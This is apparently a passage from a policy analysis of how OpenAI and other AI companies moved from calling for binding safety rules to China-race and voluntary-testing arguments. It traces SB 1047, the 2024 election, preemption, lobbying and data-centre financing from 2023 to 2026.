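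Five days later xAI's Elon Musk surprised people by supporting the bill. In a post quoted by Fortune (2024), he called the decision "a tough call" but said California should probably pass it. He cited the risk to the public and said he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years.

| Company or executive | Position in 2024 | Main reason | Use of competitiveness, national security or China |
|---|---|---|---|
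| Meta, June | Opposed | No agreed tests; burden on open models | Innovation in California, in the published passages |
| Google | Opposed | Harm to AI development in California | California's appeal to developers, in the published passages |
| Anthropic, July | Support if amended | Too much enforcement before any harm | U.S. competitiveness, which its changes would protect |
| Anthropic, August | Benefits "likely" exceed costs | Honest, compulsory safety plans | National security, as a federal matter in theory |
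| OpenAI, August | Opposed | Frontier models need federal rules | All three |
| Elon Musk, August | Supported | Risk to the public | None in the quoted post |

These differences are hard to explain by cost alone. All the companies faced the same thresholds and penalties, and Anthropic pointed out that OpenAI and Google had already adopted safety frameworks broadly similar to the ones the bill required. Compliance should therefore have cost OpenAI about as much as Anthropic. Cost is a better explanation for Meta, because the bill made the original developer responsible for unmodified copies of a covered model and for copies combined with other software, and Meta could not control copies of models it had published.

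Other opponents of the bill did emphasize liability. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a business coalition, asked Newsom for a veto and complained of "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability" (CalChamber 2024). Two technology trade associations, SIIA and CTA (2024), objected that developers could not guarantee safety under threat of legal liability when no adequate standards existed for measuring the risks. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told The Markup that "liability is alien to tech". But Kwon's letter never mentions liability, and Anthropic offered to accept more of it in exchange for less supervision, which suggests that avoiding lawsuits was not Anthropic's main aim.

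Anthropic's July letter supports a weaker version of the argument. The company had argued that private firms lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, yet when faced with a specific bill it refused to support the text as written and asked for much less state power. It did name the version it would accept, as one would expect from a company that sincerely wanted rules but disliked the drafting. OpenAI praised the bill's aims but offered no amendments, which is more consistent with seeking mainly goodwill. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's reply that Kwon's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision". That is a slight overstatement, because Kwon objected to giving enforcement to the Attorney General and a state board, though he did not say that any of the required tests or documents were unreasonable.

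A company's position did not always represent its staff. Around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement supporting SB 1047, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They would have borne little of the cost, so their support is not evidence of how much the bill would have cost, but it does suggest that understanding the technology did not naturally lead people to oppose the bill.

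### How OpenAI squared the letter with its earlier calls

Kwon presented the letter as consistent with OpenAI's record. He wrote that the company had "been clear about our support for federal regulation", and listed its voluntary commitments to the White House and the bills it supported in Congress. This is accurate on its own terms, since Altman had made his licensing proposal to the United States Senate, and nobody at that hearing asked him to endorse regulation by individual states.

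Kwon's letter supported federal regulation in principle, but none of the three bills it gave as examples, as he described them, required a developer to pass a test or submit to an audit. He described one as giving congressional backing to the government's AI Safety Institute, another as widening access to AI research resources, and the third as supporting education in AI. OpenAI's 2023 position would have remained intact if the letter had opposed the state's binding duties and endorsed equivalent federal ones, but it supported no specific measure that would have bound the company.

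Former OpenAI employees William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo (2024) replied with a letter within days. They contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had raised specific concerns, asked for changes, and then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial. They accused OpenAI of fearmongering and pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it when an actual bill appeared. They also argued that the bill mostly made companies prove they were keeping promises they had already made voluntarily. They considered the threat that developers would leave California hollow, because the rules covered anyone doing business there and OpenAI had made a similar threat about Europe without carrying it out.

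Both men had reason to think badly of OpenAI. Kokotajlo had publicly accused it of breaching internal safety procedures, and he supported the bill partly for its whistleblower protections. So their view of the company's motives deserves less weight than their points about the bill, which anyone can check. They wrote that California need not wait for Congress, because a later federal law could override the state one (Business Insider quotes this passage). Under the bill's final text, the act would not apply where federal law preempted it.

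### Whether the bill prompted the China argument

Kwon wrote to oppose SB 1047 more than two months before the November 2024 election and about five months before the Chinese developer DeepSeek alarmed American investors in January 2025, so neither event can explain OpenAI's opposition. Anticipation of DeepSeek can't explain it either, but anticipation of a Republican victory might, since the Republican platform had promised in July to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. However, Kwon's letter praised that order and cited Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress as authorities. He was writing to a Democratic legislator, so he had reason to cite Democrats whatever he expected in November, but nothing in the letter looks like preparation for a Republican government.

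Rivalry with China in general is harder to dismiss, because American companies had Chinese competition to worry about well before DeepSeek became famous. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the AI company Databricks, told The Markup in August 2024 that if SB 1047 passed, open models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. By a ranking method he had helped devise, three of the six best open models were already Chinese.

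The China argument also predated the bill. Altman had mentioned China to the Senate in May 2023, and policymakers were regularly hearing about an arms race by early 2024. In California, though, the earliest objections were that the federal government should regulate AI safety and that the bill would add to the confusion over AI rules, as a business coalition led by the state's Chamber of Commerce argued in March (CalChamber, 2024). By August 2, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) was telling Wiener that SB 1047 would weaken America's global lead in technology. On August 15, six days before Kwon's letter, The Nation (2024) reported critics' warnings that the bill would "cede the US AI lead to China".

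Altman had also published an op-ed in the *Washington Post* on July 25, four weeks before the letter, about whether democratic or authoritarian countries would lead in AI. SB 1047 had been public for more than five months when the op-ed appeared, so the bill could have influenced it. But Kwon cited the op-ed for Altman's suggestion that the United States share AI technology with allies and developing countries, which has little to do with a California safety law. It seems more likely that OpenAI already had an argument about democratic leadership and then used it against the bill.

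Kwon made that argument in only one sentence that named China, and he used it to support federal rules. In March 2025, by contrast, OpenAI proposed a voluntary approach. SB 1047 may have taught the company that it could cite rivalry with China to oppose a particular law, but it did not yet lead OpenAI to oppose binding rules in general.

The explanation based on specific bills does not easily account for what happened after the veto. With SB 1047 gone, OpenAI should have been able to call for federal licences again at little risk, but it did not. Other bills may have seemed threatening, or the fight may have made general calls for regulation riskier, since opponents had just used Altman's own words against his company. If the second possibility is right, the bill kept influencing the turn after its defeat. No document has surfaced in which executives drew that lesson, so that possibility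 remains a guess.

### Whether a preference for federal law explains the letters better

OpenAI's stated reason for opposing SB 1047 was that a state had proposed it. Some real arguments support this view. Fifty sets of rules would cost more to follow than one, and the intelligence and weapons experts who understand catastrophic threats mostly work for the federal government. People with no obvious financial interest in OpenAI agreed. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7 that she rarely commented on state bills but felt obliged to comment on this one (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). In a second letter on August 19, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the Assembly's substantial amendments but still found problems with the bill's underlying construction.

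Kwon also accepted that states could regulate deepfakes and bias in hiring. That fits a preference for federal control over matters of national security, but it fits a wish to avoid expensive rules just as well, because laws on deepfakes and hiring would probably have cost OpenAI less than audits of its most powerful models.

Other evidence separates the two explanations better. A preference for federal law does not explain OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels, where the company objected to the content of the rules, not to the level of government making them. It also gives no reason to reject a state law that would yield to any federal one, unless the company thought a federal law was near or that even a temporary state law would do harm. Wiener had told start-up founders that he had no confidence the federal government would act. Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to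 SB 1047* records that his office answered the national security objection by citing endorsements from a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI center and a former assistant secretary of defense.

Anthropic is the clearest comparison because it shared OpenAI's premise. Amodei wrote that catastrophic risks relate to national security and "might be best handled at the federal level" in theory, but that Congress probably would not act in time. He expected serious misuse to become possible in as little as one to three years, so he preferred an imperfect state law to a federal law that might never come. A preference for federal law therefore cannot by itself explain why OpenAI opposed the bill. OpenAI must also have been more willing to go without binding rules while it waited for Congress, either because it worried less about the next few years or because waiting served its interests.

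After the veto, OpenAI still favored national frameworks. In an August 2025 letter to California, OpenAI (2025) warned that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws, and by then the industry was also pressing for federal preemption. Anthropic meanwhile backed SB 53, Wiener's successor to SB 1047, and in the same statement spoke of maintaining America's lead in AI. OpenAI endorsed California bills in 2026, which suggests that its objection in 2024 was not simply that the rules came from a state.

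## The 2024 election and the new administration's priorities

When OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, it still said it wanted federal regulation. By March 2025, it was instead proposing a voluntary partnership with the government. Donald Trump had won the presidential election in between, so the election is an obvious possible cause of the change.

One explanation is that companies say what the current government rewards. AI developers need permits, contracts and export approvals, and sometimes protection from state legislation, so they have reason to use arguments that appeal to the officials who can grant them. Joe Biden's officials wanted safety commitments, while Donald Trump's wanted speed and dominance over China. Companies can change their message easily, so they adjusted it to suit the new administration.

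If this is right, companies should change their message soon after the government changes, or shortly before if they could see it coming. They should change it again when the government's priorities shift.

### What Biden and Trump wanted

Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Defense One (2024) reports that it required developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general systems that could also do serious harm, to share their safety test results with the government. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents some power over private industry. Developers did not need permission to release a model, so the order fell well short of the licensing Altman had proposed. But a record of careful testing was useful in dealing with a government that required test results.

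Trump promised at a rally in Iowa in December 2023 to cancel the order on his first day in office and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans, according to The Washington Times (2024). In its platform of July 8, 2024, the Republican Party (2024) also promised to cancel the order, which it called dangerous, and said Republicans supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The platform's two sentences on AI do not mention China or state laws.

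Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, and signed a replacement three days later. He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order but, according to Fortune (2025), did not name any policy that was holding the industry back. He also wanted a new national plan for AI, and in February the White House asked the public for suggestions. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sent theirs in March.

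On February 11, while the companies were preparing their answers, Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", as Platformer reports. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. In a passage Abiri quotes, he said some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies and surveillance. Vance also questioned the motives of companies that ask for regulation, so executives could tell fairly well which arguments the new government would welcome. They could still disagree in public, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei did when he called the summit a missed opportunity.

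The administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on July 23, 2025. The plan called for agencies to remove rules that slowed AI, speed up permits for data centres, and consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to spend federal money. It still called for the Commerce Department's testing centre to evaluate the most capable models for national security risks, but companies would take part voluntarily. Biden's officials had founded the centre as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, complaining that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

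### The campaign against state laws

Limiting state AI laws became a federal priority in the spring of 2025, after OpenAI and Google had asked for relief from them. In May, House Republicans added a clause to their budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* that Republicans offered no federal rules in exchange. According to Abiri, supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose an arms race with China. The House passed the bill on May 22. The Senate removed the clause on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

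Trump then tried to do much the same thing without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main steps. On December 11, 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, and he made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already overrode conflicting state laws.

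Officials also pressured legislators from Trump's own party. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, that would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee passed it without dissent, but on February 12, 2026, White House officials wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that they were "categorically opposed" to it, and the bill died in the Senate.

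In 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan wrote a draft bill in Congress that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act, which followed on July 23, covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as SB 1047. It would stop states from adding obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan began rewriting the bill so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

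A company that called for "one national standard" in both 2025 and 2026 could have moved from opposing regulation to accepting it. The House proposal of May 2025 would have preempted state AI laws without replacing them, so a company that supported it was opposing binding rules. By late 2026, a company could ask for preemption as part of a bill that imposed reporting duties on it.

### Donations, lobbying and campaign money

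On December 13, 2024, Altman announced that he would give $1 million of his own money to Trump's inauguration, and said that Trump would lead the country into the age of AI. Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon gave $1 million each. Meta had given nothing to the previous two inaugurations, and Microsoft had given $500,000 to each. The sums are trivial for these companies, but they show that most of the large AI companies wanted to please the new president.

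On January 21, 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Altman joined him at the White House to announce Stargate, a data-centre venture. On September 4, Altman, Zuckerberg and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended a dinner there for technology leaders, where Altman praised Trump as pro-business and pro-innovation. Anthropic's leaders were less visible, but in September 2026 they joined their competitors in signing a voluntary accord with Trump on how the companies would police themselves.

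Companies must disclose what they spend on federal lobbying. The 2023 and 2024 figures below come from *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025), and the 2025 figures come from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. The 2026 figures are sums of the quarterly figures in Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

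| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $260,000 | $1.76 million | Nearly $3 million | $3.7 million |
| Anthropic | $280,000 | $720,000 | $3.1 million | $5.7 million |

Other counts of 2023 lobbying spending differ a little, but the later rise is steep whichever is used. Center for AI Policy's *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety* puts OpenAI's total at $380,000, and the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* puts Anthropic's at $210,000.

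OpenAI increased its lobbying spending almost sevenfold in 2024, when Biden was president, and less than doubled it in 2025. Anthropic more than quadrupled its spending in 2025 while it was quarrelling with the administration. A rising lobbying budget therefore shows that a company wants more from Washington, but little about whether it agrees with the administration. Across the industry, Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that the number of lobbyists working on AI was flat from 2020 to 2022 and rose sharply from 2023, well before the election.

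Meta spent far more than either company, $26.29 million in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that it spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any big technology company. But Meta lobbies on many subjects, including social media, so its totals are a poor guide to its views on AI.

Lobbying disclosures list the subjects a company discussed but not the positions it took. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI reported contacts about cybersecurity evaluations, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information. It could have sought stronger or weaker oversight in any of them.

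Campaign money is easier to interpret because donors choose sides. In August 2025, a month after the Senate's 99–1 vote, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees that supports light federal regulation. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million, and that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each. The network had one arm for Republican candidates and another for Democrats. Brockman was spending his own money, so his gift is better evidence of his views than of OpenAI's.

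Anthropic backed the other side, helping to fund Public First, a group that supports stricter rules and spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterms, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Its best-known success came in June, when Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary. Leading the Future had spent $8 million opposing him, and Public First had spent $15 million supporting him. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman abandoned a plan to give another $25 million.

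The public was also turning against the industry. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported in late October that the AI committees were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. The committees' largest bet on the general election, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

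Leading the Future's candidates still won more often (41 of 48, against 10 of 17 for Public First), but many held safe seats, and some did not share the group's donors' views. The group spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favor of state AI regulation.

### How far companies could have expected Trump to win

Several examples of race rhetoric came before the November 2024 election. The election could have caused them only if the companies were anticipating its result, which would have required public signs that Trump was likely to win and would reward the new message.

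In July 2024, national polls put Trump two or three points ahead of Biden. Traders on Polymarket, a prediction market, gave Trump about a 60 percent chance of winning at the start of the month and about 70 percent after a gunman wounded him on July 13. His odds fell after Biden withdrew on July 21 and Vice President Kamala Harris replaced him, and by mid-August the market was close to even. Trump's choice of Vance as his running mate was a hint about AI policy, since Fortune (2024) reported that month on Vance's ties to Silicon Valley figures who wanted to limit AI regulation.

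| Statement | Date | Signs of a Trump presidency by then | Could anticipation explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman tells senators that a new agency might let China move faster | May 2023 | None about AI; Biden had not yet signed his order | No |
| Companies regularly warn policymakers about an arms race with China | Early 2024 | Trump's pledge, made only weeks before | Unlikely |
| Altman's op-ed on democratic and authoritarian AI | July 25, 2024 | Platform, Vance's selection, Trump ahead in the market | Possibly |
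| Kwon's letter against SB 1047 | August 21, 2024 | The same, but with an even race | Possibly |

The timing of the two summer statements allows for a connection, but their content matches poorly. In his *Washington Post* op-ed, Altman contrasted AI led by the United States and its allies with an authoritarian version. He called for better security and more data centres, but also for international norms focused on safety. Republicans had not promised such norms, and their platform had not linked AI to China.

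Democrats were receptive to race rhetoric. In their platform they warned of a future shaped by countries hostile to democratic values, and Harris told their convention on August 22 that she would make sure "that America, not China, wins the competition for the 21st century", as GZERO Media reports. But Democrats still wanted rules for AI, so the election mattered much more for oversight rhetoric than for race rhetoric.

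A company that thought either candidate could win would have had good reason to talk about China and keep quiet about licences. Warnings about China would be welcome under Harris and probably under Trump, while a request for licences would please at most one of them. Uncertainty about the election may therefore have affected the companies' message before anyone knew the result. OpenAI's hiring fits this explanation, since in 2024 it brought in both Chris Lehane, who had worked in Bill Clinton's White House, and Norm Coleman, a former Republican senator. But hiring from both parties may just be competent lobbying, and OpenAI had just fought a bill in California, which also gave it reason to avoid talking about licences.

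Elon Musk, on the other hand, endorsed Trump on July 13, 2024, and spent more than $250 million that year to help elect him. He still supported SB 1047 in late August, so an executive could side with Trump and ask for binding rules, at least before the election. But Musk had unusual freedom because he was useful to Trump whatever he said about AI.

### Just before and just after the vote

OpenAI's statements about China changed gradually. On November 6, 2024, the day after the election, Altman congratulated Trump and wrote that the United States had to keep its lead in developing AI with democratic values, which was essentially the argument he had made in July. On January 13, 2025, OpenAI published an economic blueprint warning that $175 billion in global investment would flow to Chinese-backed projects if the United States did not attract it. Kwon had mentioned China once in a letter about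 federal authority, but China was now one of OpenAI's main reasons for wanting government support.

OpenAI's blueprint came out a week before Trump's inauguration. The election can explain it, and so can OpenAI's need for data centres, which had been growing throughout 2024. DeepSeek's sudden fame can't, because it came about two weeks after the blueprint.

OpenAI's position on binding rules changed more clearly. Two months after the company proposed its voluntary partnership, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". Thezvi guessed that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes", which had changed since 2023. Altman said he had learned more about how the world works and had become more afraid of rules that went too far. That may be honest, but it does not explain why he abandoned even general support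 for federal regulation within seven months of Kwon's letter. The change of government does, although DeepSeek's rise and the need for capital came in the same months.

One head of a frontier developer named the election as a reason for changing policy. On January 7, 2025, Zuckerberg ended Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States and called the recent elections a cultural tipping point. He was talking about free speech on social media, so this is not direct evidence about AI regulation, but it shows that Meta was willing to change its public position to suit the new political climate before the inauguration.

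Anthropic faced the same government and kept asking for binding rules, which shows that the election was not enough to make a company drop such requests. Anthropic did adjust its tone. The Washington Examiner reports that Amodei published a post about the company's cooperation with the administration after a dispute with David Sacks, the White House's AI czar. In a separate disagreement, the administration later sought to label the company a "supply chain risk" after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon put its models to "all lawful use". That disagreement was about a contract, so it isn't good evidence that officials punished companies for asking for regulation.

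### Who set the priorities

The election may have changed which arguments worked, but the companies may also have helped shape the new administration's priorities. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) contrasts the industry's lobbying with the time when Altman came to Washington to support broad regulation. Abiri argues that companies and officials use the race argument together, because companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians prefer simple stories. Issue One's *Armies of lobbyists helped Big Tech rack up victories* says the $71 million that eight technology companies spent on lobbying in 2025 paid off.

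Frontier developers almost certainly did not prompt Trump's promise to repeal Biden's order. He made it in December 2023. OpenAI spent only $260,000 on lobbying that year, and Kwon was still praising the order eight months after the promise. Investors are a more plausible influence. Andreessen's firm, a16z, had campaigned against AI regulation since the summer of 2023, and it spent $950,000 on lobbying that year and $1.7 million the next, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). But Trump's complaint in Iowa was about censorship, an issue his party did not need investors to raise.

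The case for company influence is much stronger on preemption. The Republican platform did not mention state AI laws. OpenAI and Google asked in writing for relief from them in March 2025, and House Republicans proposed their ten-year ban in May. Conservative legislators may have come to the idea on their own, since many dislike regulation of any kind and opponents had criticized SB 1047 for a year. But the administration was acting on a request the companies had already made.

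Chip export policy shows that a company could persuade the administration to act against its own race rhetoric. Nvidia raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.9 million in 2025, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump several times. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Trump relaxed the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China in July 2025 and lifted the ban in December. Lau and colleagues describe the change more narrowly, as permission to sell one chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers after months of lobbying by Huang. A government that put beating China first probably would not have agreed to this. Nvidia sells chips and does not compete with OpenAI, so its success is only indirect evidence about the frontier developers. Anthropic, which is one of those developers, argued unsuccessfully for tighter controls.

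Trump's victory made officials receptive to arguments against regulation, and AI companies then gave them specific policies to adopt. The companies therefore influenced policy as well as adapting to the government's wishes. That influence can't explain why they first changed their message, because they had little influence over Trump's priorities before he won. It better explains why the message lasted, since each request that officials granted gave the companies a reason to make another.

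When the administration turned towards reviewing new models in the spring of 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it early access to theirs. This is consistent with the view that companies follow the government. Yet the White House was still fighting state safety laws that year, and several companies were asking for binding rules that the president had not proposed. Those companies may have been anticipating a Democratic Congress, as they could have anticipated a Trump presidency in 2024, or they may have had reasons that had little to do with elections.

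## The need for capital to build data centres

OpenAI had a reason to seek government help no matter who won the 2024 election, because it wanted far larger data centres than it could pay for. Training the most capable models and running them for hundreds of millions of users both take enormous amounts of computing. Such a company must win over investors and officials, and talk of a race with China may persuade them better than a warning that its product is dangerous.

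As an explanation of the turn, this has five steps:

1. Training and running better models came to cost more than some developers could pay from their revenue.
2. Such a developer needs other people's money. It also needs permits and electricity, which money alone cannot buy quickly.
3. Investors and officials help sooner if delay would cost them something.
4. Rivalry with China gives delay a cost, while a warning of danger gives people a reason to wait.
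5. So as a developer's need for capital grows, its executives talk more about China and less about licences.

OpenAI's own documents provide good evidence that rivalry helps a company ask for money, but there is much less evidence that supporting safety rules would have hurt its chances of raising money.

### OpenAI's search for money in 2024

Altman's fund-raising became public some months after he called for AI licensing in the Senate. Rumours of a chip venture surfaced in late 2023, and in January 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he hoped to raise $8 billion to $10 billion. A month later it put his target at $5 trillion to $7 trillion, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman seeking up to $7T for chip venture* (2024). Daniel (2024) calculated that $7 trillion was 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023. The figures came from unnamed sources, and the gap between them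 suggests the plan was still vague.

Altman had approached the government of the United Arab Emirates, among others, and foreign money made Washington's consent more important. By September 2024, OpenAI's executives had spent months discussing their plans with officials, including the national security concerns that foreign capital might raise (Bloomberg, republished by Advisor Perspectives, 2024). A company that wants Gulf money for a strategic technology has to explain why accepting it would serve the United States, and it could argue that the money would otherwise fund AI for China.

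On September 12, 2024, Biden's staff met executives at the White House to discuss power, permits and workers for data centres. The White House's *Readout of White House Roundtable on U.S. Leadership in AI Infrastructure* (2024) lists Altman, Amodei and executives from Google, Microsoft, Meta and the electricity industry among those who attended. The administration set up a task force, promised more help with permits, and offered to guide companies towards loans, grants and tax credits. It presented these steps as advancing work under Biden's 2023 executive order, which also made developers share their safety test results. A company could therefore probably have asked the administration for both help building data centres and binding rules.

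Soon afterwards OpenAI gave officials a document about 5-gigawatt data centres, each needing roughly the output of five nuclear reactors. The company argued that the United States needed them to develop better models and compete with China, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI pitched US on unprecedented data centre buildout* (2024). Joe Dominguez, head of the power company Constellation Energy, had heard that Altman wanted five to seven of them. He doubted that anyone could build even one in time to matter for national security. Seven would need 35 gigawatts, more than a third the capacity of all American nuclear plants.

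OpenAI later attached the document to a letter to the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration. Data Center Dynamics reports that OpenAI estimated the cost of a single 5-gigawatt centre at $100 billion, when investors valued the company at $157 billion and observers believed it was losing money. In the letter, OpenAI wrote that global infrastructure funds had about $175 billion to invest, and that the money would go to "our global competitors" if America did not attract it to democratic projects. OpenAI's later Economic Blueprint links the $175 billion figure to a file with October 9, 2024, in its name, so the company was probably using the argument before the election.

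In an infrastructure blueprint published on November 13, OpenAI (2024) named China as the competitor, arguing that the $175 billion would go to either American-backed or Chinese-backed projects. The company asked for economic zones with faster permits and a law to speed up construction of power lines and pipelines. It also asked the government to promise to buy energy from expensive new projects, which would reduce the risk for private lenders.

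OpenAI overstated its case when it claimed that $175 billion in global funds would go to China-backed projects if the United States did not attract the money. Investors who turn down a data centre in Ohio may choose one in France, or a toll road, and OpenAI did not name any fund that was considering a Chinese project. The claim still sheds light on OpenAI's motive, because it ties the need for outside money directly to rivalry with China. A company that paid for its own data centres would have had little reason to make that argument.

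### From the Economic Blueprint to tax credits

The warning about the $175 billion in OpenAI's Economic Blueprint of January 2025 repeated an argument that the company had already made to Biden's officials. In the online summary, OpenAI (2025) called AI "a race America can and must win". Trump's victory may have made the company more confident in its argument, but it can't have been the reason the company began using it.

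In *AI in America* (2025), the February update of its blueprint, OpenAI wrote that private markets alone might not be enough to pay for the infrastructure. It suggested that the government commit to buying what the projects produced and help lower the risk for lenders.

The same text is also early evidence of OpenAI's retreat from binding rules. It proposed a "voluntary pathway" in which developers would work with the government to define and run tests, and in return would be protected from state rules on the same risks. OpenAI described the February update as adding proposals on workforce development, so the voluntary pathway was probably in the January text too. If so, the company had moved to a voluntary approach about two months before its March submission to the White House. Both parts of the turn therefore appear in a document that also asks for financial help. This may point to a link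 between the turn and the need for capital, but a company writing to a new government will put all its requests in one place, whether or not they share a cause.

Eight days after the blueprint came out, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a company that intended to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the Japanese investment group SoftBank would be responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. The other initial shareholders were the software company Oracle and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi. Fortune (2025) reported that Elon Musk, who was feuding with Altman, claimed SoftBank had secured "well under $10B". Altman wrote that he had changed his mind about Trump and that Trump would be "incredible for the country in many ways".

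In the announcement, the partners promised to "secure American leadership" but did not mention China. At the launch, Trump called China a competitor, according to ITPro's *Stargate project*. OpenAI seems to have used the China argument more when asking officials for something than when announcing private investment. However, SoftBank co-wrote the announcement, so the wording may reflect more than OpenAI's preferences.

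By the autumn of 2025, OpenAI was asking for public money in more detail. In September it published *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), which opens with the growth of China's electricity supply. On October 27 the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Michael Kratsios, who ran the White House science and technology office. Lehane (2025) asked the government to widen a tax credit for chip factories to also cover AI data centres, the servers inside them and parts for the power grid. This would "lower the effective cost of capital", he wrote.

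To support the request, Lehane pointed out that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51, a difference he called the "electron gap". He wanted a national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year. The figures cover electricity for every purpose, so they are a poor measure of which country has more computing power for AI. But they gave officials a reason to hurry and made help for a private company's data centres look like industrial policy.

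Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* puts the credit at up to 35 percent of an investment, which would be $35 billion for a $100 billion data centre if the whole cost qualified. It argues that the "patriotic framing" disguised a request for taxpayers to subsidise speculative building. Altman repeated the request in November and said that rebuilding American industry would help everyone in the field (Business Day, 2025).

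Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, also objected. In a letter to the White House, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she wrote that OpenAI had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, more than three dollars for every dollar it earned. She also noted that the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had suggested that the government could "backstop" its data centre investments, and had then said the word "muddied the point". OpenAI had used that word in both its blueprints, mainly about energy projects. Warren went too far in accusing the company of seeking loan guarantees for its data centres, because Lehane had asked for loans and guarantees for manufacturers of grid equipment and materials. His request for tax credits, however, did cover data centres.

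In all these requests, China appears mostly as a builder of power plants and a source of finance, and hardly at all as the home of rival AI models. This is what we would expect if the need for data centres prompted the argument, since a company frightened by a Chinese model would be more likely to write about the model.

### Spending and statements, year by year

If the need for capital drove the rhetoric, spending and talk about China should have risen together. The figures below come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Hyperscalers are companies that run the largest networks of data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. The 2026 figure must include some estimates, since the companies had not yet reported the full year.

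| Year | Hyperscalers' capital expenditure | Change from previous year | OpenAI's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% | Altman asks the Senate for licences |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% | Opposition to SB 1047; pitch for data centres to compete with China |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% | Voluntary testing; warnings about Chinese finance and power; request for tax credits |
| 2026 | $777 billion | +87% | Renewed support for regulation |

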